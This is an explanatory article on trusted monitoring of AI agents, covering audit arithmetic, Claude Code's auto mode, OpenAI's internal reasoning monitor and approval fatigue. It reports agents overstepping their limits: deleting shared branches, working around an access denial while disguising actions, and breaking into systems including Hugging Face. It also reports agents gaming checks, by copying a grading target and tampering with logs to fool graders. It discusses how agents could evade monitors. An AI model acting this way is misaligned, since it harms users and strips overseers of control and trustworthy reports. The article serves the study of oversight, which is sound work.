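# Trusted monitoring of outputs and actions as an alternative to reading internals

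## What it means to review actions instead of thoughts

In trusted monitoring, a reviewer, usually a weaker AI model, supervises an AI system by reading what it says and does, flagging anything suspicious, and passing some of it to a person to examine more closely. The main alternative is to read the system's internals, meaning the numbers it computes, the memory it keeps, and the reasoning it never writes down. People need one of these methods when they want to use a system more capable than any tool they trust and have limited attention for checking it.

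AI companies now hand much of their own work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files with little human direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Nobody can read along with that much work. A system is untrusted if its overseer cannot take its good conduct for granted, even if the overseer doesn't suspect it of anything. These agents are untrusted because no leading company can yet guarantee their good conduct.

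### What there is to look at

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests. The agent deletes most of the tests, and the rest finish in seconds. An overseer could look for signs of this in several places.

The internals hold the fullest record, but people can only partly decode it. In a language model, they are mostly activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes to produce each word. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, finds that simple tools for reading activations have begun to be used in production. More advanced tools are still too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

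The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. In the example, it might include a remark that the database tests are the slow ones and nobody will miss them. Taylor rates it the most informative signal currently available, but the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit it. It may need to produce text in order to compute, even though the words have little to do with the computation. Or it may hide content in its choice of words, where a reader wouldn't notice. The signal is also weakening. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier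 models.

A monitor that doesn't read a system's internals can review its outputs and actions. An output is anything the system hands over, such as a final message that all tests pass. An action is anything it does that changes the world outside it, such as running a delete command. The distinction is a bit blurry, since code in a chat message is only an output until somebody runs it.

A trusted monitor sees a model's outputs and actions but not its internals. It also sees the request behind the actions, because deleting files is suspicious only if nobody asked for it. Designers can choose whether to show it the reasoning trace as well. Davies and Bearman distinguish monitors that read only actions, only reasoning, or both. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an "auto mode" whose monitor sees actions but no reasoning.

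How far can actions alone take an overseer? Taylor calls this kind of monitoring a floor. It works when the harmful act gives itself away, as the deletion does, and it is not sufficient by itself. An agent that plants a subtle flaw in a new file of code leaves behind an action that looks like ordinary work. Whether monitoring actions and intervening on suspicious ones can prevent enough harm is a point on which the interviewed experts disagreed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

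### Why trust the weaker model

Trusted monitoring uses a less able model to check a more able one because deception takes skill. To pass bad work on purpose without being caught, a monitor would have to notice when someone is testing it and behave well then, work out which items to let through, and keep this up over thousands of reviews. Leading models already have part of that skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes models that can sometimes tell an evaluation from real use, which allows them to behave differently in the two. If an older and weaker model can't tell them apart, its test results are better evidence of how it behaves in real use. The overseer can then trust the model because of what it is unable to do, and nobody has to show that it has good values.

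An overseer's main worry about a capable monitor is collusion, where the monitor knowingly passes bad conduct because it sides with the system it reviews or gains from doing so. A second copy of the untrusted system is the most obvious risk, since any hidden goal in one copy is probably in the other too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses collusion by automated monitors and proposes either using only weaker, trusted models as supervisors or taking specific measures to prevent it.

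Calling a model "trusted" is still a judgement, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from many countries, counts it as a core research gap that nobody has verified whether overseer AIs are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intended. A weak model can still be dishonest, though it is less likely to succeed at it. How strongly this supports trusting a particular model depends on how well people have tested that model.

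A weaker monitor also has a higher miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Even an honest monitor will often miss a flaw in code that it could not have written itself. The capability gap between the monitor and the untrusted systems is likely to widen, because each new generation of those systems is more capable. To keep up, the overseer must find grounds to trust a stronger monitor.

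### From suspicion to response

In a typical review regime, the untrusted system proposes an action, and the monitor reads it and gives it a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. Every action that scores above a threshold the overseer chose beforehand is flagged. Some of the flagged actions then go to an audit, which is a closer examination by a human or a stronger reviewer. Audits take more resources than the monitor's review, and the audit budget is the number or share of actions the overseer can audit.

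The mildest response to a suspicious action is to block it and let the system try another way. The overseer can also replace the action with one from the trusted model or a new attempt by the untrusted system, or stop the system altogether. The UK AI Security Institute mentions rolling back as a further option. Review can prevent the harm only if it happens before the action runs. After that, the overseer can only repair the harm, if it is repairable, and prevent the next one.

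Safety and usefulness together describe how well a review regime works. Safety is the chance that no harmful action gets through or, where harms are many and small, the share of them that the regime stops. Usefulness is the share of the untrusted system's valuable work that still gets done. It is easy to get perfect safety alone by switching the system off, or perfect usefulness alone by letting every action through. A review regime is worthwhile only if it does better than giving all the work to the trusted model, which is fairly safe but completes only what a weak model can do.

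Moving the threshold trades safety against usefulness. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items the monitor flags. Even small false-alarm rates add up because agents act in long chains. If a task takes 100 harmless actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of finishing without an interruption is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it is about 90%.

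In experiments since late 2023, weak monitors with limited audits have improved safety with some loss of usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls this line of research nascent. Developers have started to apply such techniques to agents as they run. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no one has yet demonstrated a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the techniques are sufficient for deploying a powerful model that might be misaligned.

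### A million actions

The main difficulty in the arithmetic is that harmful actions are rare. Suppose an untrusted system takes 1,000,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful, so the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful) is 0.01%. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of the rest.

It raises 80 true alarms. It also raises 9,999 false ones, which is 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions. Of the 10,079 flags, only 80 are real, or 0.8%. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

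share of flags that are real = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

and here it gives 0.00008 / 0.010079, the same 0.8%.

If the overseer can audit only 1,000 flags and picks them at random, the audits find 8 harmful actions on average. Another 72 are among the unaudited flags, and the monitor never flagged the remaining 20.

With the monitor, a thousand audits catch only eight of the 100 harmful actions, but that is about eighty times as many as random auditing would catch. A thousand random audits of all million actions would find 0.1 harmful ones on average.

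The overseer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Even if the monitor missed nothing, just under 1% of its flags would be real, because false alarms would still far outnumber harmful actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with the miss rate unchanged, would leave about 1,080 flags, and auditing 1,000 of them at random would find about 74 harmful actions.

An easier improvement is to audit the flagged actions with the highest scores first, instead of picking at random. The monitor has already scored each action, so the overseer only has to sort them. Suppose 50 harmful actions, half of the total, score above some stricter threshold, along with only 950 harmless ones. Auditing those 1,000 actions would find 50 harmful ones, compared with 8 when the same number were picked at random.

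| How the overseer spends 1,000 audits | Harmful actions found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| At random from all 1,000,000 actions | 0.1 |
| At random from the 10,079 flags | 8 |
| The 1,000 highest scores, ranked as above | 50 |
| The 1,000 highest scores, if every real flag outranks every false one | 80 |

The figure of 50 is based on an assumption about how well the scores separate harmful flags from harmless ones. If both had the same distribution of scores, auditing the highest scores first would find no more harmful actions than auditing at random. An untrusted system that knows what looks suspicious could also keep its harmful actions near the bottom of the flagged pile, and auditing from the top would then find fewer of them than a random draw. That's a reason to spend part of the audit budget on randomly chosen flags even when the ranking seems good.

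How reassuring 8 finds are depends on the kind of harm. If all 100 harmful actions come from one system with a recurring fault, a single find is enough to stop it, and the chance that 1,000 random audits of the flagged actions miss all 80 harmful ones is about 1 in 4,000. But if only one of the million actions is harmful, and it is catastrophic, the same monitoring and auditing has an 8% chance of finding it.

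Real audit budgets can be much tighter than this. Pistillo and colleagues, working from Anthropic's disclosures, report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (logs of an agent's work) a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, compared with one in ten in the example. The monitors also flag a smaller share of transcripts than the imaginary one does. They flag one or two in a thousand, so if nearly all transcripts are harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%. The 50 are not a random sample, because automated filtering narrows the flags before a person looks. A harmful transcript that the filter ranks too low will almost certainly never reach a human.

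### When the untrusted system is a person

So far the only objection to reading internals has been that it is difficult, but reading those of a digital person would also raise a moral objection. A digital person is a mind running on a computer that has moral status comparable to a human's. The clearest case would be a brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. None exists yet. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a few such minds could become a great many within a fraction of a human lifetime. It also expects that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital person would do 2.7 years of thinking in a day. No human could read those thoughts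 as they happened, and most people would object to anyone reading their own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for human workers. A digital person would be as easy to record as an AI agent but would have a human's claim to privacy. Judging digital people only by their conduct would be close to what the law mostly does with people now.

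Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without being able to read it. In principle, someone could run a digital person this way, and the machine's owner would learn nothing about the person's thoughts. An overseer who reviews an ordinary AI system's actions can still inspect its internals later, after an incident or once better tools arrive. If the mind is encrypted, the overseer can't do this without a key, even if the monitor's miss rate turns out to be too high.

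Some harms would also never appear as actions. One example is what Bostrom calls mind crime, which is harm to conscious beings that exist only inside another mind's computation, such as a simulated person imagined in enough detail to suffer. The monitor would receive nothing to score, so such harm wouldn't count towards its miss rate.

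## Claude Code's auto mode, which sees actions but not reasoning

Many programmers already rely on the monitor in Claude Code. The agent used to ask the programmer for permission before it edited files or ran most commands on their computer. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which another AI model answers those requests instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving every action by hand and switching the checks off. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

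Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes accidents at the company in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help and went further than the user wanted. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, and it tuned the monitor to catch them, along with honest mistakes. The monitor should also stop an agent that is pursuing a goal of its own, but Anthropic wrote in March that it wasn't seeing such agents in practice. Most of the test results are therefore about well-meaning agents that overstep, and they are much weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch an agent that is trying to hide something.

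### Which actions the monitor reviews

Many actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review, since this changes nothing. The agent can also edit most files inside the project folder without review, because programmers keep a history of those files and can undo a bad edit. The monitor reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, changes outside the project and launching more agents. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

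The review has two stages. A fast filter reads the proposed action and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If not, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the second stage runs only on the few that look suspicious.

In both stages the model checks the action against a list of things to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling a security check. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is harder. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The monitor should block the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.

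Auto mode only loosely fits the idea of a trusted monitor. In March the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could be the agent. The default monitor is now Sonnet 5, but Anthropic says that if it is unavailable, Claude Code can fall back on the model running the session. In both cases a model may review another copy of itself, which risks collusion. This may be tolerable when the problem is carelessness, though two copies will probably miss some of the same mistakes.

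### Why it doesn't read the agent's reasoning

The monitor sees what the user wrote and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent wants to carry out. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote. Anthropic designed it this way to keep the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a branch belonged to the agent.

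Claude Code also withholds tool results from the monitor, such as the output of a command or the contents of a file or web page. These results can contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. The monitor can't be hijacked by text it never reads. A separate program scans the results for injections and warns the agent.

The monitor did worse on real overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. The monitor missed the fewest harmful actions when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for. These comparisons support the design, but they don't isolate the effect of the agent's reasoning, because Anthropic added the agent's messages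 and the tool results together.

This design limits what the monitor can catch. If the agent wants to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. An action that looks harmless will also pass even if the agent has written down a bad reason for taking it. Anthropic regards monitors that read reasoning, such as OpenAI's internal one, as a complement to auto mode.

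Auto mode also judges a command before anyone has seen what it does, which is a weakness because a short command can start a long program with effects that depend on its contents. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Shall We Approve?*, using 682 programming tasks, each with a legitimate request that could lead to a specific harm. With auto mode on, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its monitor with one that saw a report of what each command had done in a trial run in an isolated copy of the workspace. Harm fell to 10.0%, and the share of tasks completed safely stayed about the same, at 45.5% compared with 44.0%. Neither the agent nor the monitor was an Anthropic model, so the absolute rates may not carry over to Claude. But the agent and the reviewing model were the same in both conditions, so the improvement is fairly good evidence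 that a monitor needs more than the text of a command.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions and reported results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Number of actions | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
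| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but makes the monitor somewhat less safe. If false alarms were independent, an agent would have roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting through 100 harmless actions without one with the fast filter alone, and about a 67% chance with both stages. But the miss rate on overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17% when the second stage is added.

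Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 actions in a million are harmful, and that the monitor reviews all million. The second stage would prevent about 81,000 harmless actions from being blocked, but let about 10 more harmful ones run. Most programmers would probably accept that if those 10 actions deleted branches that someone could restore, but they might not if one of them wiped out a customer database.

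The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is also very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, of which the monitor missed about 9. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The other two rates are much more precise, at about 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms and 4% to 7% for missed leaks.

Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be the hardest for a monitor to catch too, so the true miss rate could lie above the whole interval. A larger sample collected the same way would not fix this. Anthropic generated the leak attempts, and real leaks may look different.

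In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to Anthropic, under the current rules, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on overwriting history, because the user must also name the branch. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports this approach, using a benchmark that specifies in advance which jobs, branches and other targets the agent may change.

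*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to make the user's purpose clear but leave the scope vague. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the harmful ones. More than a third of all the actions never reached the monitor, because they were edits inside the project folder. Among the 160 actions the monitor did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

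Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and Anthropic used actions from ordinary work. That seems right, but it means the monitor has no single miss rate. A programmer who gives precise instructions might see a rate near Anthropic's, while one who habitually gives vague instructions like "tidy this up" could see a much higher rate.

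### Approval fatigue

With a 17% miss rate, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, as Anthropic wrote in March. It is better than nothing for people who have turned the checks off. Its overall benefit depends heavily on how many users are in each group, and the evidence suggests that few of them review carefully.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests in March and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine, harmless commands and ought to be approved, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is more telling because it shows that they do object to some things. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

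Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains it with decades of research on automation. A person supervising an agent also has their own work to do, and the agent produces more text than they can follow. When nearly every request is routine, people fall back on quick, habitual judgement and find it hard to return to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

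Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage lasts beyond a single session. People who let a machine do a task lose practice at it and become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they are needed. If a developer trains an agent by treating each approval as a sign of good work, the agent may also learn from careless approvals to write plans that are easy to skim.

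Auto mode drastically reduces the number of requests, which might at least help with the fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets three hundred and ends up clicking "approve" out of habit. A system that sends more requests can therefore be less safe. But Bainbridge's problem remains, since someone who rarely gets a request may have lost track of what the agent is doing.

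Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies. An agent could present a finished batch of related changes for review instead of asking about each step. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from quick approval. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, though this is a form of workplace surveillance and an employer could misuse the results.

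### The August 2026 study

Anthropic used a planted error of this kind to compare people with auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

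The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how often each combination of decisions occurred.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

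If Claude Code had required approval from both the monitor and the tester, it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a surprisingly small gain. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, a lower rate than for the commands it caught. So whatever made a command hard for the monitor to catch seems to have made it hard for the testers too.

Fatigue shows up in the results but can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the account that Mitchell and colleagues give, but even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, not understood the commands, or not cared much about a test environment.

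The low stakes are a real problem for the comparison. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer working on a company's live database would presumably look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger. Stakes would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap, but 13.6% is not a good estimate of how people behave when mistakes have real consequences.

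The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas many of auto mode's known misses depend on what the user meant. A person should have an advantage in those cases, because a programmer who typed "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant, while the monitor has to infer it. An experiment with ambiguous commands in the testers' own projects could produce quite different results. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the research company used. If it drew them from a short list, the 1,053 trials provide less evidence about the monitor than about the testers.

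The study also did not measure false alarms, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate comes from the March tests, and Anthropic has changed the monitor since then.

To support the experiment, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would look low even if auto mode prevented nothing.

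Outside researchers have bypassed the monitor with attacks designed to evade it. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic's most impressive figure is the least informative about auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through prompt injection with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But with auto mode off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the result is due almost entirely to the models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

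### What it costs and how much work gets done

The main benefit is that people can leave the agent alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action. Anthropic also says that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because the keenest users adopted it first.

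Results from outside Anthropic are less favorable. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% of tasks with no approval step to 14.8% with auto mode, but safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The runs without approval used a different program to operate the agent, which may explain some of the drop in safe completions. The tasks were also much more dangerous than ordinary programming, so a monitor had many more reasons to intervene.

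Each review adds a short delay and uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. In August Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the monitor's tokens in Claude Code, but it still counts separate calls to the monitor towards the usage of enterprise and some other customers. In the browser version of Claude, Anthropic warns that auto mode uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes.

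After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits repeated attempts. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, an agent that attempts three harmful actions has about a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

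The limit has less effect when nobody is at the keyboard. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run at the limit. Anthropic's current documentation says the agent carries on working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but it also means that an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions no longer has to stop.

Some users switch back to manual approval when mistakes would have serious consequences. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and another at the self-driving company Nuro who does the same before sending comments to other teams. Anthropic gives similar advice and states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

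On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week. The published safety figures come from Claude Code and may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but users can't take back a sent email and may struggle to recover a payment. In the browser, users can choose manual approval, auto mode or no checks. Anthropic advises them to stay close, or to consider approving each action themselves, when Claude handles money, important files or messages sent in their name.

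## OpenAI's internal monitor and what reading the reasoning adds

OpenAI lets the monitor of its internal coding agents read nearly everything that Anthropic withholds from auto mode's monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described the system, which it had been running for five months on the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor sees the whole session, including the instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning trace, its tool calls and the results. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level, then alerts staff.

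OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. The agents it monitored need close watching because they can access some internal systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change it.

### Five months of sessions

The monitor read tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 of them raised alerts of moderate severity. Many of these alerts came from tests in which employees provoked bad behaviour. No real session reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly works towards its own goal.

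The behaviour the monitor did find looks much like the overeager conduct that Anthropic describes. Agents worked around restrictions to finish a job, especially when the wording of a request encouraged it. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, disguising some of its actions, before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI realised that its own standing instructions had encouraged this, and after it rewrote them, similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop. Another agent, after receiving the same question about the time hundreds of times, began telling the user to run harmful commands, including one that would delete the user's access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

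OpenAI saw no sign of motives beyond the assigned task, such as self-preservation. The strength of this evidence depends on the monitor's miss rate, which the company says it can't yet measure with confidence on real traffic. Suppose five sessions involved scheming and the monitor's chance of missing each one was independent of the others. With a 50% miss rate, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. With a 90% miss rate, it would miss all five 59% of the time, but if there were 50 such sessions, it would miss them all only about 0.5% of the time. The lack of detections is therefore decent evidence against widespread scheming but weak evidence against a handful of skilful cases.

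OpenAI had two partial checks on the miss rate. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This check has the same weakness as Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, since employees can only report what they notice. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several ways.

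Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from bespoke or local setups. With tens of millions of sessions, that could still be 10,000 sessions or more. If agents behaved the same way there as elsewhere, only about one moderate alert would have been missed, or 0.1% of 1,000. The number would be higher if agents behaved worse in unusual setups or could tell that they weren't being monitored.

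That figure covered only coding agents in standard use, so it left out a much larger gap in monitoring. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

### Delay and privacy

Auto mode checks an action before it runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor reviewed a session within 30 minutes after it ended, so it could not prevent anything in that session. If an agent leaked a file in the first minute of a three-hour task, staff might hear about it three and a half hours later.

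OpenAI said that a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security and could eventually let it check actions before they happen. Checking each action in advance would take a lot of computation for a monitor that reads so much. If it reread everything so far before each of 100 equally long steps, it would read about 50 times as much text as it does by reading the session once at the end. Software can store and reuse part of that work, but a monitor that sees only a short list of tool calls has a clear advantage because it has less to read.

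People see only the sessions that the monitor flags. OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its employees' work other people read, while still letting staff step in when something looks wrong. The privacy is only partial, because the monitor still reads everything and the company has to protect very revealing logs.

The rule also reduces safety, though probably only slightly. Nobody finds the monitor's misses by reading unflagged sessions, but random reading seldom turns up rare misconduct. OpenAI can learn more by planting misconduct in test sessions and counting how often the monitor catches it, which doesn't require anyone to read a colleague's work.

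Using such a strong model as the monitor brings back the risk of collusion, since a model watching copies of itself might not report them. OpenAI also runs other monitors over the same sessions, including older models. Other companies face this problem too. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They want independent evaluators to test six claims about such monitors, including that the monitors are trusted.

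### What shows first in the reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning helps most when the agent knows or suspects that it is doing something wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package without access to the original. The agent wondered in its reasoning whether there was "a grading integrity issue", then broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and submitted the copy. A reviewer who saw only the submission would have seen a correct package. The break-in was visible in the tool calls, but a reviewer would have had to recognise it among a long series of test inputs.

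In the July evaluations, models also sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to make it look as if they had found an answer honestly. OpenAI reports that they were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning. They were trying to deceive the automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

A reasoning trace can also reveal a long plan while its first steps still look harmless. An agent that reads a configuration file to find passwords takes the same action as one that reads it to fix a bug. If an agent suspects that it is in a test, that suspicion may not show in its actions.

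In experiments reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning traces were usually easier to monitor. They judged leading models to be generally, but not perfectly, monitorable this way. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which already relied on the method.

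This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that auto mode did worse when its monitor also saw the agent's messages and tool results. The results probably differ because the kinds of misconduct differ. An overeager agent often believes that it has permission, so its writing sincerely argues for letting it proceed and may persuade the monitor. An agent that knows it is cheating has to think about how to cheat, and that planning may appear in its reasoning. Messages addressed to a user also differ from a reasoning trace.

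Some misconduct shows only in an agent's actions. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong branch, or does something harmful out of habit without deliberating, its reasoning trace will look innocent. Harm can also build up when many agents each make a small, reasonable-looking demand on a shared system. The total traffic may then be alarming even though no single trace is.

### A day's warning

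After the July break-in, OpenAI ran its reasoning monitors over the agents' logs. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, had it been running. The agents first ran commands there on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. By that estimate, the monitor would have alerted OpenAI roughly nine days earlier.

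There are several reasons to discount this claim. OpenAI says that, for its review of the logs, it used what it had learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. The claim is also about the system as it stood in late August. A monitor will naturally do well on a case its makers have already studied, and the next incident may look different.

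OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reasoning monitors offer little practical protection, because a monitor that detects misconduct in one session won't necessarily raise useful alerts across millions. That is too strong as a general claim, since the March system read tens of millions of sessions and raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts. But those were programming sessions, whereas the July evaluations asked agents to attack software. Nearly every trace would have been full of talk about break-ins, and telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one could have been much harder.

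An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

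OpenAI also tried action-only review on some of the sessions from the incident, using its auto-review system, in which a model reviews tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI doesn't say how early the first of those flags would have come, so we can't tell from the day's warning how much reading the reasoning helped. The warning is much better evidence that OpenAI should have been running some monitor on those evaluations.

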